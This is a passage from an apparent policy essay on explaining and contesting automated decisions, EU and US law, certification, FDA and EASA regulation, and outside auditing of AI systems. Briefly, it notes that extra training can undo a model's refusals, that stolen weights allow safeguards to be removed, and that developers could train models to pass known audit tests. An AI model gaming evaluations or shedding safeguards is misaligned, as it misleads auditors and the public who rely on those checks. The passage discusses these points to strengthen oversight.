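Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that are often confused. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all. Experts can establish this on everyone's behalf with tests and audits, so a behavioural guarantee provides much of the justification. Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision in future, for example by gaining more work experience. Contestability concerns a decision already made, and Huang and Grote define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. To trigger a review, the information need only show a serious possibility of error.

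Offering an applicant recourse means assuming that the decision was sound and that she should change. If she contests the decision, she thinks something may have gone wrong, and the organisation may prefer her not to find out what. One counterfactual will also rarely serve both purposes, because advice on recourse must concern things she can change, such as her debts, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her race or age.

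A counterfactual can be poor advice even for recourse. It describes a different set of facts but not how to bring them about, and it may treat those facts as independent when they aren't. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job may have to move house, which could change other entries on her form.

A counterfactual can be powerful evidence for someone alleging discrimination. If a company would have interviewed an applicant had he been white, with everything else the same, he has a strong reason to demand a review. But the evidence is often incomplete. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom companies rejected for jobs after he took personality tests. Even if he had shown that a better score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his condition lowered his score and had little bearing on the work.

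Sometimes discrimination also shows up only when two or more features change together. Suppose a hiring program requires 10 points for an interview and adds one for being white and one for being a man, and that a woman who isn't white gets 8. Changing only her race or only her sex would raise her score to 9, so neither counterfactual would reveal the discrimination, but changing both would get her an interview. With three features of two values each, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten features there are 1,023.

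A guarantee could do better than individual questions here. If a lender proved that changing an applicant's age never changes its decision, the proof would cover every applicant at once. A proof of this kind would not rule out indirect discrimination, such as a model's use of postcodes in a city where they closely follow race.

A model can be sound in general but wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model rates a vegan at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the link between veganism and fatigue is reasonable. But he has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to argue that he is among the 5% of people a 95% accurate model gets wrong, but he can make this argument only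 if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the organisation isn't enough. They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the law and the kind of decision involved. Unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The proposal is untested, and case workers cost money. Some critics would rather have independent institutions check that models are safe, but Huang and Grote object that this takes away the individual's ability to act for herself.

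Their remedy gives the applicant a limited version of what Shen calls level 2 access, the ability to run the model, but no insight into how the model works. Much of what she needs in order to contest a decision is therefore evidence about how the model behaves on her own case and small variations of it, which a general guarantee doesn't provide.

### Public bodies

A public body also has to show that it used its power legitimately. If a council uses a model to decide who gets housing, people are entitled to ask what the model is meant to predict and why that should determine who gets a home. Huang and Grote cite Binns's argument that officials should justify such rules by principles that citizens share.

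Testing a system can't answer these questions, because developers choose what it should predict before they test it. In one well-known case, developers used the cost of patients' health care as a measure of how much care they needed. A patient who gets little treatment costs little, however ill she is, so software could predict costs almost perfectly and still direct help to the wrong people. Similarly, an exam authority that uses a school's past results to set a student's grade may have an accurate model of schools, but it still owes the student an explanation of why other students' results should affect hers.

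Officials can give this kind of explanation without knowing what each number in a neural network does. Their task is harder when the law lists the only grounds on which they may decide. A good success rate doesn't show that a model used only those grounds, and for a black box, showing this could require a complete account of its computation. The case for rules that people can read is strongest for public decisions of this kind.

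French law partly requires such explanations. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a person can ask how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about her, what data it used, and what parameters it applied to her case, with their weights where appropriate. A scorecard could provide this information directly, but she would learn almost nothing from a list of a neural network's weights.

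### What the law requires

The main European and American duties differ in who must receive an explanation and what it must contain.

| Law | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Insight into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation, to the person affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Not necessarily, if it can say how different data would have changed the result |
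| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider, to the organisation using it | How to interpret the outputs and use them properly | Some, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not necessarily |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender, to the refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | Enough to identify the main factors |

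Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations can make such decisions when a contract requires them, when the person consents or when another law allows it. In the first two cases, they must let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in a recital, which is part of the law's non-binding preamble.

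Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) therefore argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the law gave people much less than many commentators claimed. On their reading, Article 15 entitled people to general information about how a system works, but not to the reasons for a particular decision. They pointed out that even this entitlement applied only to fully automated decisions with significant effects.

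*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), tested this reading. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

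The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result of the decision. The right's main purpose is to let them contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court rejected the 2017 reading on this point.

The Court still requires only a modest explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy Article 15, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is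 close to a counterfactual. Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed counterfactuals with Chris Russell as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box.

A company must give an explanation even if the calculation is complex, and the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". Faithfulness is therefore a legal requirement as well as a scientific one, and a plausible account of a different calculation isn't enough. The woman may not be able to check this herself, but a company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court held that EU law rules out Austria's general exemption for trade secrets.

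The judgment also separates the applicant's right to check her record from her right to an explanation. Article 15 guarantees access to the data themselves. This may be the most useful right in the GDPR for the applicant with the mistyped income, who could ask for her file without asking how the model works.

The judgment leaves room for a lender to think that one counterfactual of its own choosing is enough, since the Court has approved of that kind of explanation. But the counterfactual about debts would not help the applicant contest the refusal, which the Court says is the purpose of the right. Huang and Grote's analysis suggests that national courts should ask whether an explanation would help someone find an error, as well as whether it is true and easy to understand.

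Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi correctly said that the right covers only fully automated decisions, though the Court has since interpreted that category broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when another company sends the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's broader warning is also still valid, since the GDPR doesn't entitle anyone to inspect the whole algorithm.

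### The AI Act and American credit law

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, so much of the required information is about its behaviour. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a human makes the final choice, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

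This summer the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The rules had been due in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The December 2027 date also applies to credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

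Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a lender's system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on it. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, the GDPR is her safer basis for a claim, provided the decision was fully automated.

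American law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the stated reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders generally give up to four reasons, such as card balances too high for her credit limits.

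In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders can't avoid this duty to give specific reasons by using an algorithm too complex to explain. The guidance only interprets existing law, so the duty would remain if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

To comply, a lender has to know which factors counted most against a particular applicant, and it can't learn this from a general accuracy figure. If its model is a black box, it can estimate this by running the model with altered inputs, but the answer may depend on whom it compares her with. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one comparison. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 8 for time in her job. If applicants who only just qualified average 14 and 9, she falls furthest short on income. If all applicants average 11 and 12, she falls furthest short on time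 in her job. The lender could lawfully give either as the main reason, and she would probably respond quite differently to each.

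## Who can vouch for a system that its users cannot check?

Most people who depend on a behavioural guarantee have to rely on someone else's word. A patient can't test a hospital's software on 1,000 scans, and hardly anyone can read a proof about a neural network. People who rely on the guarantee therefore have to judge those reporting the evidence as well as the evidence.

### Trust in the people who deploy a system

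Shen distinguishes three judgements. The organisation that deploys a system judges whether it is trustworthy. The person who uses the system makes her own judgement, often from different evidence. She also has to judge the organisation, whose interests may differ from hers.

In his example, a developer believes its product is accurate and fair, so it lets the product act with little supervision. A user agrees that the product is accurate but doubts that it is fair. She wants a person to check more of its decisions but can't change that setting, so she stops using the product. Sharing the evidence might not settle this, because two people can read the same test results and still disagree about how much harm a failure would do.

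Shen adds that trust in people can spare someone the work of assessing the AI. A patient who trusts her hospital may reasonably accept the software it chose. But the hospital may itself have taken the seller's word, as many hospitals probably did with Epic's first sepsis model. Such a chain of trust is justified only if somebody in it has tested the system properly.

### The case for independent certification

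Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that independent bodies should do this testing and certify the results. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose half the diagnostic systems on sale are good and worth £100,000 to a hospital, and the other half are poor and worth £40,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £70,000. If a good system costs £80,000 to supply, its makers will leave the market. A reliable certificate would let them charge what their system is worth.

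Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because publishing a system's weaknesses helps the company's competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, which gives the company a reason to say little. Investors also struggle to judge the risks. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

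One proposed certificate for AI systems would cover outcomes as well as internal procedures. None of the ten existing laws, standards, labels and tools compared for the proposal required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The certificate's design borrows from three other industries.

| Industry | Existing practice | Proposed use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Ranks evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials | Higher grades of certificate require stronger evidence |
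| Green building (the LEED scheme) | Combines points from several areas into one of four levels | Buyers who aren't experts can compare systems |
| Data security (the SOC 2 standard) | Business customers demand an independent audit before buying | A voluntary certificate becomes hard to do without |

The LEED comparison needs care because a building can make up for mediocre water use with excellent insulation, but good paperwork doesn't help a patient whose fracture the software missed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do want a minimum standard for risk beneath the grades, which could address this problem if it were strict enough.

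Certifying benefits is also harder than certifying accuracy, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Even the large 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model didn't test whether the model's alerts saved lives. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that developers already hold much of the evidence an entry-level certificate would need. This is plausible for test results and incident records, but less so for evidence of benefits.

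Of the ten instruments, they rate only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, as a strong signal to buyers. This label made survey participants more willing to accept an AI's diagnosis, though it did not certify how often the diagnoses were right. A certificate can therefore succeed commercially even if it is a poor guide to what buyers most want to know.

Buyers may also ignore certificates and choose on price or convenience. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore want procurement rules, insurers and regulators to take certificates into account. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 takes a step in this direction by creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against the state's safety and governance objectives.

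### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA vouches for some AI systems that patients can't check. If a product resembles one already on the market, its maker can usually apply by showing that the two are substantially equivalent, often without a new clinical trial. IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, had no such predecessor, so it went through a procedure for new kinds of device, which also set rules for later products of the same kind.

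Those rules require clinical tests under the expected conditions of use. The maker must report how many cases the software detects, how many unaffected people it clears, and how often its positive and negative results are right. It must also test whether people can use the device properly, provide training in taking good pictures, and describe the algorithm to the FDA. But the rules don't require the software to explain individual diagnoses.

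The FDA's 2024 principles on transparency, written with the Canadian and British regulators, likewise focus on a device's purpose, development and performance, and include its logic only "when available".

Explanations matter more in deciding which software the FDA reviews at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they needn't rely mainly on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. For exempt software, the law in effect accepts the professional's review in place of the FDA's. The experiments on explanations give only weak support for this, because people who saw reasons often still accepted wrong advice.

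A maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the tests the maker will run and the results the new version must achieve.

For example, a maker might plan to retrain its software for a new camera, and to release the new version only if it detects at least 87% of cases in a test on 1,000 new patients. If the version passes, the maker can release it without applying to the FDA again. The FDA will have reviewed the plan for the test but not the result, so patients depend on the maker to run the test honestly.

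### Machine learning in aviation

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects from companies seeking approval for machine learning. The paper is guidance, not yet law. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the machine-learning component should work, such as light, weather and camera blur. The test data must cover the whole range, and applicants must check performance across every pair of conditions. For safety-related uses, no test case may also appear in the training data.

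The applicant should also put a limit on how much worse the system could perform in use than it did in development. One formula that EASA gives for this limit is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training cases and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The number d measures how flexible the type of model is. Roughly, it is the largest number of cases for which models of that type could reproduce any set of yes/no answers.

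If d is 10,000, N is a million and δ is 5%, the limit is about 23 percentage points. Software that is wrong on 2% of its training cases could therefore be wrong on up to 25% of cases in use. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

For now, it suggests using a large separate test set instead. With 10,000 independent test cases, the true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. This supports Shen's argument, because the applicant gets a much tighter limit on the error rate by running the system than by analysing the type of model. The limit holds only if the test cases resemble the cases the system is used on.

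EASA nevertheless calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It wants engineers, certifiers and accident investigators to have detailed insight into the system, and pilots and air traffic controllers to get explanations they can use while working. The applicant chooses the methods, and EASA's examples include saliency maps. Some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network they were meant to explain.

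EASA uses "explainability" more broadly than most researchers do, to include requirements that a system indicate its confidence level, detect inputs from outside its approved conditions, and record data for investigators. EASA says that explaining a system is impractical until there is confidence in its performance, so an explanation can't make up for poor test results.

Where an applicant can't make a system transparent enough to meet all the objectives, EASA wants other measures to reduce the remaining risk. It also won't, at first, accept machine learning in components at the two most safety-critical levels. This limit is sensible given the uncertainty, because a component whose failure would do less harm needs a less demanding guarantee.

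EASA doesn't currently accept systems that keep learning in use. The concept paper lists the checks a company must repeat when it changes an approved system. Moving a system to a different airport requires new data and new performance tests, because the surroundings have changed. If the company moves it to a new computer, it needs no new training data but must verify that the model still works properly there.

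| | FDA | EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of behaviour | Performance tests for the stated medical use, sometimes including a clinical trial | Tests across the defined conditions, with a limit on how far performance could drop |
| Explainability | Mainly information about purpose and performance; some software that professionals can review is exempt | Detailed insight for engineers, certifiers and investigators; usable explanations for pilots and controllers |
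| Updates | New review for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them | No learning in use; the company repeats the relevant checks |

EASA is basing its formal rules on this concept paper. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications, which AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) describes as supporting systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations with no person present. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

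In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that the level of explanation should suit "the safety and operational context". It adds that software tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Mathematical proof checkers rely on the same principle.

### General-purpose models

Both regimes start from a stated use, which a general-purpose language model doesn't have. An official can't define the operating conditions of a chatbot that people ask about everything from tax returns to chest pains.

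Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, which are serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a model that isn't under investigation may never have been evaluated.

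In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. These evaluators could learn about internal incidents and unreleased versions, which METR has said matter for judging future models. The pledges are voluntary, and their value will depend on who chooses the evaluators, what they can see and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

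OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In Shen's terms, a safety case would combine many behaviour certificates and state how they support the conclusion. A reader could then challenge a single step, such as the assumption that an agent will have no internet access.

A bad safety case can create false confidence. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but a public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found the document had missed serious dangers. People involved in preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. Someone other than the author should therefore try to refute a safety case before anyone relies on it.

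### What outside auditors need to see

An outside auditor who tries to refute a developer's claims needs enough access to the system. Cen and Alur treat being able to run the finished model as the minimum, and this avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the results are a good guide to the system's behaviour only if the auditor tests the same version that people use, with the same instructions and tools.

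Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires access to a model's internal numbers and the ability to train the model further. Further training can reveal abilities that the model's normal behaviour hides. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests may comply after a little extra training, which matters if someone could steal the model and retrain it.

They also want auditors to see the developer's documents, training data and internal test results. An auditor who knows which tests the developer ran can look for what those tests left out. She may need this information as much as she needs access to the model.

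Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors this access. Someone who copied a model's weights could run it without paying for its development and could remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and training data may contain personal information. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards for each kind of access. Auditors could run their programs through a controlled interface that doesn't let them download the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company. Contracts could require confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors.

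These safeguards answer much of the objection, though a small auditing firm may find them expensive. Auditors also don't need the deepest access for every claim. A hospital can measure a product's average accuracy on its own scans by running the product on them. Checking a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities justifies much deeper access, and even that may not be enough.

### Publishing the tests without publishing the model

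A company can keep its model secret and still publish what it measured, which cases it used, who chose them and how many tests the system failed. Waymo's crash reports are public, although its software isn't. If a company instead published every parameter of its model but no test results, an ordinary user would have almost nothing to judge the system by.

Openness about testing matters because a developer can choose which results to show. Suppose a hospital requires 85% accuracy and a product's true accuracy is 80%. In a test on 100 random scans, the product has about a 13% chance of getting at least 85 right. If the developer runs ten such tests, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will reach 85%. Publishing only a test that reached 85% would mislead the hospital into thinking the product met its requirement, even though the result was real. The ten results together would show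 an accuracy of about 80%.

Registering a test in advance makes it harder for a company to withhold the results, because readers can see whether they were published. If every company had to publish its results, those that disclose honestly would also be at less of a disadvantage. Neither measure requires outsiders to understand the model.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to approve its products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that industry may capture certification bodies, so they want public-interest governance and disclosure of conflicts of interest. They also propose checking regularly that different certifiers reach consistent conclusions. Without these checks, companies could choose the most lenient certifier.

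Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

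The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. An AI audit is also harder to recheck than a measurement of smoke from a chimney. Still, regulators could copy most of the arrangement by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditors themselves and asking a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

### Certificates for systems that have changed

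If a developer updates a model every month but has it audited once a year, the audit certificate applies to the current version for about one month in 12. An auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the files she tested, and anyone with access to the files in use can check whether they match. Customers who use the model over the internet usually can't check this. Even if the fingerprints match, the instructions and tools around the model may have changed.

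Even an unchanged system can become less trustworthy as its surroundings change. A certificate should therefore state the version and conditions it covers, when it expires, and which changes would end it sooner. EASA's list of checks to repeat after each kind of change is a useful example. For models that change often, an independent auditor could run an agreed set of tests on every new version before release. The auditor would have to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly so that the developer couldn't train the model to pass them.
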